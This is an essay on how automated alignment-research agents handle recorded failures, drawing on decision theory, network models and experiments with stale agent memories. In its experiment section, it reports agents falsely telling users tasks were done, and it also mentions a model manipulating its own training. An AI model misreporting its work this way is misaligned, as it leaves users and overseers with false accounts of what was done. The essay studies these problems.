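# Will Automated Alignment Researchers Treat Recorded Failures as Settled?

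## What a recorded dead end is and how an automated researcher meets it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. AI agents now carry out parts of this research. Before choosing an experiment, an agent reads about earlier ones, and much of what it reads is about approaches that did not work.

Suppose an agent wants to stop a language model from agreeing with its users' mistakes. Three years ago, a researcher wrote in the agent's notes that asking the model to criticise its own draft before replying does not work. That researcher had tested a small model that could barely follow the instruction, and the agent is working with a far stronger one. The agent can spend a few hours of computing on the idea or move on to the next. A field that hands its work to such agents may lose methods that would succeed on present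 models if the agents always move on, but it will keep repeating the same failed experiment if they never do.

### What an automated alignment researcher does

Much alignment research is like ordinary experimental science. Researchers train a model in a new way, then measure whether it deceives or flatters less. Other alignment research consists of argument, for example about what evidence could show that a system more capable than its overseers is safe. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls these two kinds empirical and conceptual, and expects people to judge the empirical kind more reliably. His case for automating the work is that if AI labour speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work depends on people, who are slow and scarce, there may not be enough time for the safety work.

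An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment research with little human direction. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that provides the model with tools, memory, instructions and evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Early on, people set the research directions and agents run the experiments. Later, the agents also propose the directions, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

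At that later stage, agents make most of the decisions to reject ideas. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute count judging whether a direction is worth pursuing among the hardest tasks to supervise, because it has no clear criterion and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A supervisor who is unsure which directions deserve effort will find it hard to notice that an agent has skipped a good one.

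### Three meanings of "failed"

A recorded dead end is an approach that someone tried or analysed without success, according to a document or memory. The failure record is the written entry, which may be in a paper, a database or an agent's memory file. "Failed" in such an entry can mean that someone proved the approach cannot work, that an experiment found no effect, or that somebody dropped the project.

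A sound proof of impossibility remains valid over time. Rice's theorem, a standard result of computability theory, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that works only for programs engineers have built to be checkable, so "nobody can verify that an AI system is safe" would be a careless summary of it. An agent using a record of this kind therefore needs the assumption list, meaning the premises that must hold for the negative result to follow. It should look for a premise that the new problem does not satisfy, because repeating the same attempt on a larger model would be pointless.

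An experiment that found no effect supports a much narrower conclusion, that one implementation, on one model and with one budget, produced no measurable gain. The method may do nothing, but the sample may also have been too small to show a modest effect, the code may have had a bug, or the model may have lacked an ability the method depends on, as in the case of the self-criticism note.

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, describes a case from a benchmark of scientific programming tasks in which an agent had to predict one person's brain recordings from another's. The agent trained three variants of a neural network, and each run hit the time limit on an ordinary processor. A separate agent, whose job was to write failure records, traced all three failures to slow computation and recommended plain linear regression, which passed. The failed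 runs showed only that these neural networks were too slow on that processor within that time limit. An agent with faster hardware that read only "neural networks fail here" would have drawn a conclusion that nobody had shown to be true. The processor and the time limit are scope conditions, which are stated limits on where a negative result holds, such as model size, task or budget. In Wang's format, the record-writer must choose whether the implementation, the method or the hypothesis failed, and whether the failure is local, tied to a particular regime or general.

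Dropped projects are the loosest of the three. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) lists sabbatical work that its author "failed fast" on before moving on, with mostly negative results. Write-ups like this are useful, but they also reflect how much time one person had and what else looked promising that month. Larger teams make similar choices. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into more readable parts. The update's title announces both negative results on downstream tasks and a decision to give the research lower priority. A one-line summary in an agent's notes could easily merge the finding and the choice about staff time into "sparse autoencoders do not work".

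Cheap labour matters most for dropped projects, because researchers often stopped them to make better use of their time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost of its agents at about $22 an hour, and suggests that by running many experiments they could succeed in directions that human researchers "might otherwise have given up on". That depends on whether the agents take up such directions at all.

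An out-of-date record was correct when it was written but no longer fits present conditions. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) produced a small-scale example in *Experience Rot*. After an agent had learned to enter participants in a calendar tool's "attendees" field, the researchers renamed the field "guests", and the agent kept using the old name. A revisit trigger is an observable change, named in advance, that reopens a recorded dead end. For the self-criticism note, the trigger might be "test again on any model that finds planted errors in its own drafts more than half the time".

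### Training and lookup

A failure record can reach an agent through training. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, which include papers, blog posts and forum arguments about failed methods. After training, the record remains as a tendency in the model's output. The model may say that self-criticism does not help when asked about it, or may leave it off a list of ideas, which is harder to notice. A supervisor cannot easily find the document responsible in either case, and the details that would limit the claim (the year, the size of the model, the budget) are easily lost in training. A failure that twenty surveys repeat may also influence the model more than one that a single paper reports, even if all twenty surveys rest on the same experiment.

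A model's training text is also older than the model, so the experiments it describes used earlier, usually weaker models. This record will therefore tend to understate how well a method would work on the newer model if the method's success depends on the model's ability.

The other route is lookup, where the model reads the text while it works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a harness, built at Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which an agent finds such text in a shared survey of the literature, a forum where other agents post their results, and a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. The memory file matters because each round of work begins as a fresh session, so an agent has to read about even its own earlier failures.

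Text that an agent looks up has a visible source, so the agent can open the original paper, see which model the researchers used and discount the result accordingly. But agents may not do this. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models inherited business memories, each with a link to its source, and let them open only two sources. The models rarely chose to check a prohibition that read as settled, and they mostly kept obeying it after a newer document had withdrawn it.

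The distinction affects how a bad record can be corrected. Editing an entry in a forum or a memory file changes what the next agent reads, but editing a blog post doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. A well-written record that the model looks up later may still counteract what it learned. The two routes also affect each other, since an agent's training shapes how it interprets what it looks up, and a survey written by an agent this year may become training text for a later model.

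### Over-deference and under-deference

Over-deference means failing to retry a recorded dead end when the evidence and current conditions justify another attempt. Under-deference means repeating a recorded failure when nothing relevant has changed. Any measure that reduces one of these errors is liable to increase the other.

Under-deference is the easier of the two to see, because the agent wastes time repeating failed work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to repair a damaged language model. It tried one technique after 19 minutes, dropped it when it visibly failed, and tried it again after nearly six hours, having lost track of its earlier result. A second agent worked from a record of previous attempts, which marked that technique as a dead end from the start.

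Over-deference to recorded failures leads to missed discoveries. These are hard to notice because no log contains the experiment that an agent decided against, and no accident follows that would lead an investigator back to the decision. How much a missed retry matters depends on the resources it would have required, how likely the result was to have changed, and how valuable a success would have been. An observer can at least measure the retry rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent tests an approach recorded as failed. A low rate doesn't prove over-deference, because the right rate may be zero if every record is still correct.

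Human science has made both mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point to whole fields that rejected well-supported ideas, and to others that spent enormous effort on unproductive hypotheses. But human researchers differ from one another, so a stubborn group may ignore the general verdict and turn out to be right. Automated researchers could be more uniform. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents' errors are more correlated because the agents share weights, data and training, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failure modes. If one agent passes over the self-criticism idea because of an old note, its copies may well do the same.

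### The case for keeping records, and the worry about them

Failure records are still worth keeping, because published papers leave out most of what their authors tried and separate groups rediscover the same dead ends. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Records could save at most that share, and probably much less, because somebody has to fail first and many runs fail through poor execution of a workable plan.

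Wang wants a project "to pay for a failed route only once", and his experiments give some evidence that failure records help. On 38 programming tasks, a second attempt without a record solved no more than the first, while a second attempt with one structured failure record raised the success rate from 31.6% to 36.8%, or two more tasks. On three problems about a system of wave equations, an agent without records solved none and an agent with only the failure records solved all three. These samples are small, and it is unclear how much such lessons help on new problems. Wang's records helped with two of four tasks on a related system of equations, but *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) summarises earlier work in which lessons from failures fixed the tasks they came from and rarely helped on new ones.

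Liu and colleagues also come closest to stating the opposite worry in writing. They gave agents either a polished account of a known solution or a fuller package that included earlier failures, and asked them to improve on the solution. Agents with the package got a faster start on all five tasks, but on two of them the agent without it finished ahead, using moves that were not in the package. When the researchers repeated those two tasks with an older and weaker model, the package helped. They conclude that a record of past attempts can confine an agent capable of more than the record contains. They propose marking each entry with the class of model that produced it, so that later models "can discount claims that no longer apply".

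This is close to over-deference, but not quite a case of it. The package also recommended strategies, and the stronger agent seems to have followed them too closely. It did not reject an approach because it was recorded as a failure. Wang wants to keep a bank of failures from becoming "only a veto list", and his solution is to include an alternative in each record. That gives the next agent something else to try, but it does not tell the agent when the failed approach is worth trying again.

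No direct test of over-deference in alignment research appears to exist. Such a test would give an automated alignment researcher a record saying that an alignment method failed, change the conditions so that the method now works, and compare how often it retries the method with how often agents do when the record is still correct. The closest experiments concern software tools, business decisions and engineering benchmarks. In Xu and colleagues' calendar experiment, a short program could check whether the participants had been saved. Many alignment methods have no such check, so even an agent that retried one might not be able to tell whether it now worked.

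## Theoretical models of when to retry a recorded failure

To say that an agent defers too much to its records, an observer needs a standard for when it should have tried again. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, supplies a simple one. A retry is worthwhile when

(chance the approach works now) × (chance a test shows it) × (value of a success) > (cost of the test)

Value and cost have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of computing. The second term is there because a test can miss a method that works.

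### What one failure does to the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untried approach has a 20% chance of working and that a test misses a working approach 30% of the time. For simplicity, assume the test never shows a false success. A researcher runs the test once and sees no effect. Before the test, there was a 6% chance (20% × 30%) that the approach worked and the test would miss it, and an 80% chance that the approach did not work. After the null result, the approach therefore has a 6 in 86 chance of working, or about 7%.

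The 7% figure is right for someone working under the same conditions. An agent that reads the record later, with a stronger model, also has to consider whether the old test still applies. If there is an even chance that the old result is irrelevant to present conditions, the agent should average 7% with the original 20%, which gives about 13.5%.

These chances determine how valuable a success must be to justify a retry. At 7%, a retry has about a 5% chance of producing a visible success (7% × 70%), so the success must be worth about 20 times the resources the test uses. At 13.5%, that multiple falls to about 11. Doubt about whether the record is current nearly halves the threshold, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the approach itself.

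| How the agent reads the record | Chance the approach works now | Value-to-cost ratio that justifies a test |
|---|---|---|
| No record exists | 20% | 7 |
| One failure, same conditions | 7% | 20 |
| One failure, with an even chance that it no longer applies | 13.5% | 11 |
| Two independent failures, same conditions | 2% | 65 |
| One failure in three documents, counted as three failures | 0.7% | over 200 |
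| "Failed" read as zero chance | 0% | no ratio is high enough |

The last two rows show mistakes. An agent that finds the same experiment in a paper, a survey and a forum post, and counts it as three failures, raises the threshold about tenfold. An agent that reads "failed" as a zero probability of success never retries, because the expected value of success is then zero, however valuable success would be. Later evidence can't change this, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

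The chance that a record no longer applies should grow with its age. If a fifth of the records that still applied went out of date each year, about half would be out of date after three years, the age of the self-criticism note in the opening example. The threshold would then fall from 20 to about 15 after one year, 11 after three and just under 8 after ten. It would stay above 7, the threshold for an untried approach, unless the new conditions favour the method. They probably do for the self-criticism note, so the agent could reasonably start from a chance above 20%.

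Real tests also produce false successes, which limits how freely an agent should retry. If one in twenty approaches that do not work passed the test, nearly half of the successes from retrying approaches with a 7% chance of working would be false, and about three in ten would be false at 13.5%. In alignment, a false success can do more harm than a missed one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. A successful retry therefore needs a second test before people rely on it, and the calculation should include the expected resources for that test.

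A failed retry also has some value, because it shows later agents that the approach still does not work on a current model and gives them better reason to leave it alone. The simple rule omits this benefit, so its threshold is a little too high for an agent whose records others will read.

### The hot stove effect

Wrong rejections are harder to correct than wrong acceptances. A learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly keeps collecting data on the options it likes, so further results will lower its estimate of any option it overrates. But it stops trying the options it underrates, and so gets no new data that could correct those estimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect.

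Suppose a learner drops any option whose first result is below zero. If an option's results average +0.5, with random noise of standard deviation 1, its first result will be negative 31% of the time. The learner then never finds out that the option was good, and its estimate stays at about −0.6 on average. An option that averages −0.5 gives a misleading positive first result just as often, but the learner then tries it again, and after enough trials the average of its results turns negative.

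An agent might give a recorded failure less attention than other ideas rather than avoid it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains in this milder case. His learner takes two samples of an option whose true average is zero, then ten more if the average so far is positive, or one more if it is negative. With noise of standard deviation 1, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

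The estimate is too low on average because a good first impression is diluted by more further results than a bad one. Suppose the true average is zero. If the first two results average +1, ten further results will on average pull the estimate down to +1/6. If the first two average −1, a single further result will on average pull it up only to −2/3. Denrell proves that this bias occurs for any distribution of results, provided that the learner takes more samples after a better first impression. The bias is larger when results are noisier and fades as the number of samples grows.

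Denrell also considers learners who apply Bayes' rule and so allow for the small number of samples behind a bad first impression. Their beliefs are correct on average across all learners, but when the results and the prior beliefs are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end up with a belief that is too low. The average is correct because the minority who overestimate are off by more.

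The wrong entries in a collection of failure records are therefore likely to be among those with the least data. In the illustration above, about seven in every hundred records of a single failed test would concern an approach that works, and an agent could not tell which from the entries alone. Researchers are more likely to discover mistakes about methods they accepted than about methods they rejected, because they keep using the accepted ones.

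There is some evidence that the effect occurs in people. The research page *Hot Stove Effect* summarises Dittmar and Duchin's (2016) study of the past careers of chief executives and finance chiefs. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, although a bad experience could make someone cautious for other reasons. An agent that reads a failure record inherits somebody else's decision to stop without having had the experience itself. The mechanism should still apply, because the bias depends only on data collection stopping.

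Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower or less precise, or when memory is less reliable, but learners then spend longer on options that really are poor. A good memory for agents therefore has a drawback, because a file that never loses an entry also prevents accidental retries. The agent that forgot its failed repair technique wasted time on it, but the same lapse could have helped if conditions had changed since the first attempt. Deliberate retries are a less wasteful way to get this benefit than a bad memory, since the agent can choose which records to doubt.

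Other people can also break the pattern. The *Hot Stove Effect* page notes that friends and employers expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. In research, a colleague who never accepted the consensus may supply the missing data.

### Researchers who share their results

Sharing results can correct one researcher's mistake, but it can also spread a mistake to everyone. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers who are choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They understand the established treatment so well that they would learn nothing about whether the new one is better by studying the old one further. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so the last two test the new one.

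The new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of coming out slightly against it, so both do 16% of the time (40% × 40%). When that happens and all four researchers hear both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now favours it, so nobody tests it again and the group abandons it permanently. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

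Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers with random starting beliefs and varied who could see whose results. In one arrangement, a ring, each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, while in another everyone saw all the results. The ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. In groups of six, a disappointing result for the new treatment made four times as many researchers switch when everyone saw all the results as in the most reliable network.

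Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), found that extreme starting beliefs can also keep a group exploring. When he combined them with limited information, however, the group never reached agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to habits that people are slow to change and to noise in communication. It argues that many such obstacles improve a group's final answer because they keep several solutions under consideration for longer.

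A shared database of failures resembles the arrangement in which everyone sees everything, since one early negative result reaches every agent. Whether this is a serious danger depends heavily on the model's settings. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that was very hard to detect. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model with other values. For groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time and vanished by 52.5%. It also shrank when researchers collected more data in each round.

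Larger groups benefited less from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and the tiny difference between treatments that Zollman originally used, full sharing led to the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But full sharing took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. Withholding failure records from agents would therefore be a slow way to keep them exploring. The danger of settling on the worse option is greatest where evidence is sparse and differences are small. Conceptual questions in alignment probably fit this description better than training runs with a numerical score.

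Rosenstock and colleagues suggest leaving communication open and changing how researchers respond to it. Some could keep investigating an option that looks less promising, or the field could require a minimum amount of data before anyone rejects a theory. They also re-examine a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) in which each of eight agents tries the apparently worse option with a fixed probability, much like a retry rate. The ring did better than full sharing when that probability was 5%, but worse when it was 35%. In this model, shared records do harm only when agents seldom try the option that looks worse, and the harm shrinks as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

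Other modelling work also gives reason to avoid a general rule. The simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) indicate that the best network depends on how its members learn from one another. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) calls the relation between networks and beliefs "quite complex".

There is little historical evidence that sharing has this effect. Philosophers often illustrate it with peptic ulcers. In the usual account, a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach, and doctors then abandoned the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly any research on the bacterial idea.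 One search for papers that mentioned both ulcers and bacteria returned ten, most of which were not part of that research.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. They argue that when a wrong result circulates widely, it also reaches more people who might spot the flaw, which usually leads to a controversy in which some researchers carry on. This is reassuring about human science, but their argument depends on readers reacting differently to the same result.

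### Agents that make the same mistake

Rosenstock and colleagues' result for large groups may not apply to automated research, even though developers can run hundreds of agents. Their simulated researchers start with different, randomly chosen beliefs, so in a group of a hundred, at least one is practically certain to favour the new treatment at the outset. But a hundred copies of one model that read the same record may all start with the same belief. If that belief is slightly unfavourable, none of them tests the treatment, however many there are. The simulations do not include this case, but it follows from how they work.

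Shared weights and training data make some uniformity of this kind likely. Bowkis and colleagues add that developers may train agents against the same reward model, a system that scores outputs during training, in which case the agents inherit its biases. Human researchers also share biases and methods, but they do not share one set of weights.

Their argument is about safety assessments. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe look like strong evidence, but the evidence is much weaker if all ten depend on the same unproven assumption. Applying this to failure records goes beyond their argument. If a hundred agents read the same record and each judge the approach hopeless, they add little to what the record already contained, although a supervisor might take their agreement for confirmation.

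A dead end is less likely to be retried when agents make the same decisions. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of retrying one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one retries it is 99.4%. If they are copies that in effect make one shared decision, the chance is 5%. If they form ten groups and each group makes one decision independently of the others, it is about 40%.

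The average retry rate is 5% in all of these arrangements, so a supervisor who tracked only that average would miss the difference between them. With one shared decision, an average of 95 out of 100 dead ends would get no retries, and the other five would get a hundred each, most of them redundant. Counting the dead ends that have been retried at least once under current conditions would be more useful.

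Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so copies of a model that read the same record do not always act alike. Developers can also vary the instructions or use models from different companies. Uniformity has one advantage, because a developer who finds that the agents are too deferential can change an instruction they all share, which is much faster than changing the habits of a whole field of human researchers.

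Records can also go out of date together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would undermine all the research that assumed it could not. Failure records could also share an assumption. If fifty methods failed because models could not find errors in their own reasoning, the first model that can do this well would call all fifty records into question. An agent that judged each record separately, by its age alone, could easily miss the shared assumption.

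### Where cheap experiments help

Over-deference to recorded failures is largely harmless for short training runs with a reliable numerical score, because agents can test everything again at little cost. At the roughly $22 an hour that Anthropic reported for its agents, a four-hour retry costs about $88. If the approach has a 13.5% chance of working, a success would need to be worth about $930 to justify the test. At 7%, it would need to be worth about $1,800. A method that makes a widely used model more honest is surely worth more than that. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that repeated testing corrects errors well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics.

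Low costs help only if agents run the tests. An agent that takes a recorded failure to mean zero chance of success will not spend even one dollar on a retry. Retrying everything is also a problem. Ten thousand retries at $88 each would cost $880,000 and, at the false-success rate assumed earlier, would produce nearly 500 false successes and a similar number of real ones. Separating the two will not be cheap if people do it, so it still makes sense to choose which records to test again.

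Retries are harder to justify for methods that may work only if a developer applies them throughout the training of a large model. If such a run costs $5 million, a retry at 13.5% makes sense only when a success is worth more than about $50 million, and few developers would let an agent start the run on its own. A small pilot is cheaper but less likely to show the effect. If the method first failed because the model was too weak, a pilot on a weak model repeats the conditions of that failure.

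In conceptual work there may be no experiment to run. Suppose a record dismisses an argument about how people could check a system more capable than themselves. An agent can write an improved version for a few dollars, but experts then have to read it, and they may not recognise a sound argument. If they recognise one only one time in five, the value-to-cost threshold at 13.5% rises from about 11 to 37. They will also accept some wrong arguments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Cheap labour makes this worse, because an agent that can write a thousand versions of a failed argument will eventually produce one that a reviewer wrongly accepts.

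## Experiments that give agents out-of-date records

The calculations above assume an agent that considers whether a record might be out of date. Experimenters can test this by giving an agent a record, changing the situation it describes, and watching whether the agent checks before relying on it. Most of these experiments use records of success, so an agent that treats an old result as current repeats something that no longer works. With a recorded dead end, the same mistake leads the agent to avoid something that has started to work.

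### Tools that changed without notice

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. They renamed the "attendees" field, changed whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and changed whether day 0 of the week meant Sunday or Monday. An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on the same version or the other one. Novice agents received only the second task. The services returned the same confirmation for outdated and correct requests, but agents could search the current documentation or look up what the service had stored at any time.

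The researchers ran six models this way, with two kinds of documentation. The incomplete kind gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for example that priority is a number from 1 to 4.

| Documentation | Success with no experience | Success with valid experience | Success with out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

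When the documentation was incomplete, novices had to guess. They succeeded in every run when January was month 1, as most people would expect, and in 40% of runs when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience did worse than the novices because they all began with the old meaning.

The results with complete documentation are more worrying, since the agent could have found the right answer with one search. The 49% comes from cases where the agent did not need to search, because it already had the tool's definition, which listed the current field or value. In one run, the model GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

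Experience made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. Novices searched it in every run when only the documentation named the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Among agents with experience, at most 6% searched before making their first change. Their written reasoning referred to the earlier task about as often when the experience was out of date (25% of runs) as when it was valid (24%), so a supervisor reading it would have had little warning. The final reports were no better, because in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

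Agents with more experience did worse after a change, with success falling from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Ten successes on the old version are better evidence than one about how that version works, but they add no evidence about the new one. An agent that finds ten old papers reporting that a method failed could make a similar error if all ten used models too weak for the method.

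These figures come from agents whose earlier task was still in the same conversation. An automated alignment researcher more often reads notes from a previous session. Xu and colleagues compared the two cases on tasks that needed some information from the earlier session, such as who was on a review panel. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation and by 27 points when it was in a memory file the agent had written. Agents with a memory file searched the documentation in 24% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation, but the researchers did not test why.

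Success rates also differed greatly between models. With complete documentation and the current fields in view, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5% of runs after a change, while Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 100%. Qwen3.8-Flash usually made the outdated request too, but it then checked what the service had stored and corrected the mistake.

### What made agents check

Xu and colleagues tried several additions that might prompt an agent to doubt its experience. The table gives their results with complete documentation. Agents with valid experience needed 2.9 model calls per task, where a model call is one request to the language model for its next step.

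| Addition | Success with out-of-date experience | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 3.7 |
| Current documentation next to the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| Service shows what it stored after each change | 79% | 4.6 |
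| Instruction to look up the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The standing instruction was in the system prompt, the general instructions an agent receives before any request. During the first task, 98% of agents obeyed it, but only 4% did during the second, when it mattered. Moving the same sentence next to the request made every agent search. It also raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task when the experience was still valid.

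When the documentation lacked the answer, the instruction next to the request again made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Telling agents to look up the stored result raised success to 69%, though they made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 when they had valid experience.

Research on a new model usually resembles the incomplete case. If nobody has tried self-criticism on a model released last month, an agent can't find out from the literature whether it works on that model. A harness that makes the agent reread the literature before rejecting an idea may help it discover that the old experiment used a small model, but the agent would still need to test the new model.

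Liu and colleagues propose marking each record with the class of model that produced it. Xu and colleagues tested a related label by adding the service's version number to the memory file. Agents then searched the documentation more often (44% of runs instead of 24%), but the loss from out-of-date experience fell only from 27 to 20 points. A model-class label might do better, because "tested on a very small model" suggests which way the result could change, while "version 2.2" does not. Still, Xu and colleagues' result is a reason to test such labels before relying on them.

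In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's history of its first task with one they had written, in which the agent looked up the stored result after making its request. Agents then succeeded 88% of the time after a change, compared with 46% when they had done the first task themselves. They had copied the check along with the outdated request, and 84% looked up their result. When the researchers deleted the checking step from the history, success fell to 58%.

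That single step reduced the loss caused by out-of-date experience from about 36 points to 11, which suggests that a failure record might encourage checking if it showed how its author had checked. Nobody appears to have tried this with records of failed research. When agents had done the first task themselves, the loss was 54 points, so experimenters who write the records themselves may underestimate how badly agents handle real ones.

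When an agent acts on an out-of-date record of success, the result can reveal the mistake. In the runs where the tool definition was current, agents that made an outdated request and then looked at the result recovered in 94 of 97 cases. An agent that follows an out-of-date record of failure doesn't try the approach, so it gets no result that could correct the record, and this produces the hot stove effect. To check the record, the agent would have to run the abandoned experiment again, which can take far more than a few extra model calls.

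### A warning that no longer applied

The record in Nakayashiki's experiments is closer to a recorded dead end, because it warns against repeating something that a company has tried. The agent manages growth for a software company and inherits six one-line memories. One of them says that a discount attracted new customers but that renewals then fell by 12 percentage points, and calls the discount "unsuitable for repeat use". A later analysis withdraws this advice, but nobody updates the memory. The agent may open the sources of two memories, and if it opens the source of the warning, it also receives the later analysis. A competitor then cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting.

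Nakayashiki varied whether the memory contained the warning and whether the warning still held. The version without the warning kept the good news about new customers and replaced the rest with neutral statements. The table shows how often six models chose the discount when they decided for themselves which sources to open.

| Memory | Warning still valid, so the discount is a mistake | Warning withdrawn, so the discount is the right choice |
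|---|---|---|
| Contains the warning | 1 of 150 | 34 of 150 |
| Omits the warning | 32 of 150 | 129 of 150 |

A short failure record can both help and harm. In 150 decisions, the warning prevented 31 mistaken discounts when it was valid and 95 correct ones when it was out of date. If giving a mistaken discount and withholding a correct one were equally harmful, the warning would help on balance as long as fewer than about one in four such warnings were out of date. That threshold could be quite different in research, where missing a method may do far more harm than wasting a test. The experiment does not show how often real warnings go out of date, and Nakayashiki does not claim that the agents' habits are irrational on average.

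The agents failed to act on the correction mainly because they never saw it. When the memory contained the warning, they opened its source in about 20% of runs, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked two sources at random. When the memory omitted the warning, they opened the same source in 67% of runs. A specific, confident warning therefore seems to have made the agents less likely to check its source.

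Nakayashiki then used one of the agent's two choices to open the relevant source. The number of agents that chose the discount after its withdrawal rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Some of the few that still refused had sensible reasons, such as distrusting a single reanalysis that appeared at a convenient moment. In a further test on ten other models, correct decisions rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

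A model may check the source of a warning in one situation but not in another, so one good test result is not enough to conclude that an agent handles old records well. Claude Haiku 4.5 never opened the source of the discount warning in the main experiment, but it opened the source of the warning every time in one version of a second scenario, about a supplier with a history of late deliveries.

The number of sources that an agent could open mattered a great deal.

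| Sources the agent may open, out of six | Runs in which it opened the source of the warning | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents gave the warning low priority when checks were scarce, but most reached it once they could open four sources. Allowing more checks could therefore solve much of the problem where checking means opening a document. An agent with hundreds of recorded dead ends and only enough computing to retest five is closer to the first row, where checks were scarce.

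Nakayashiki also tested simple ways to direct the agents' attention. Showing the date of the latest source beside each memory produced no measurable improvement, although the result was too uncertain to rule out a small one. Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule to prefer memories that stated a limit or prohibition on an option they were considering. When the memories included three warnings, one of them out of date, and agents could open two sources, the rule raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similar sentence that favoured the oldest memories had no effect.

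The successful rule directs agents towards warnings in general rather than out-of-date ones in particular. When agents could open only one source, they chose the out-of-date warning in 44% of runs, not far above the 33% expected if they had picked among the three warnings at random. The scenario also made the forbidden option attractive, whereas an agent may not even consider an alignment method that everyone abandoned years ago. The rule would then never apply to that method.

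The comparison is also limited because someone had already written the correction, and Nakayashiki's agents could find it with one request. A failed alignment method has a correction on file only if another researcher has already retried it. Other work on stale memory has a related limit. STALE, a benchmark by Chao and colleagues (2026), tests whether models and memory systems recognise that a stored memory is no longer valid. Nakayashiki places it among the benchmarks that supply the newer evidence directly, so the model does not have to decide whether to look for it. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) is about agents whose memories conflict, so it also assumes that a second memory exists.

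### Keeping the logs and discarding the lessons

A failure record can also be wrong from the start, because it is usually somebody's interpretation of what happened. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such a mistake could outlast its record through "error reproduction". A wrong rule influences what the agent does on its next task. The agent later draws new rules from the log of that task, and one of these may repeat the error even if someone has since deleted the first rule.

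Avoidance rules seem especially open to this. Suppose an agent's notes say that self-criticism does not help, so the agent never tries it again. An agent that summarises the later logs will find nothing to contradict the rule.

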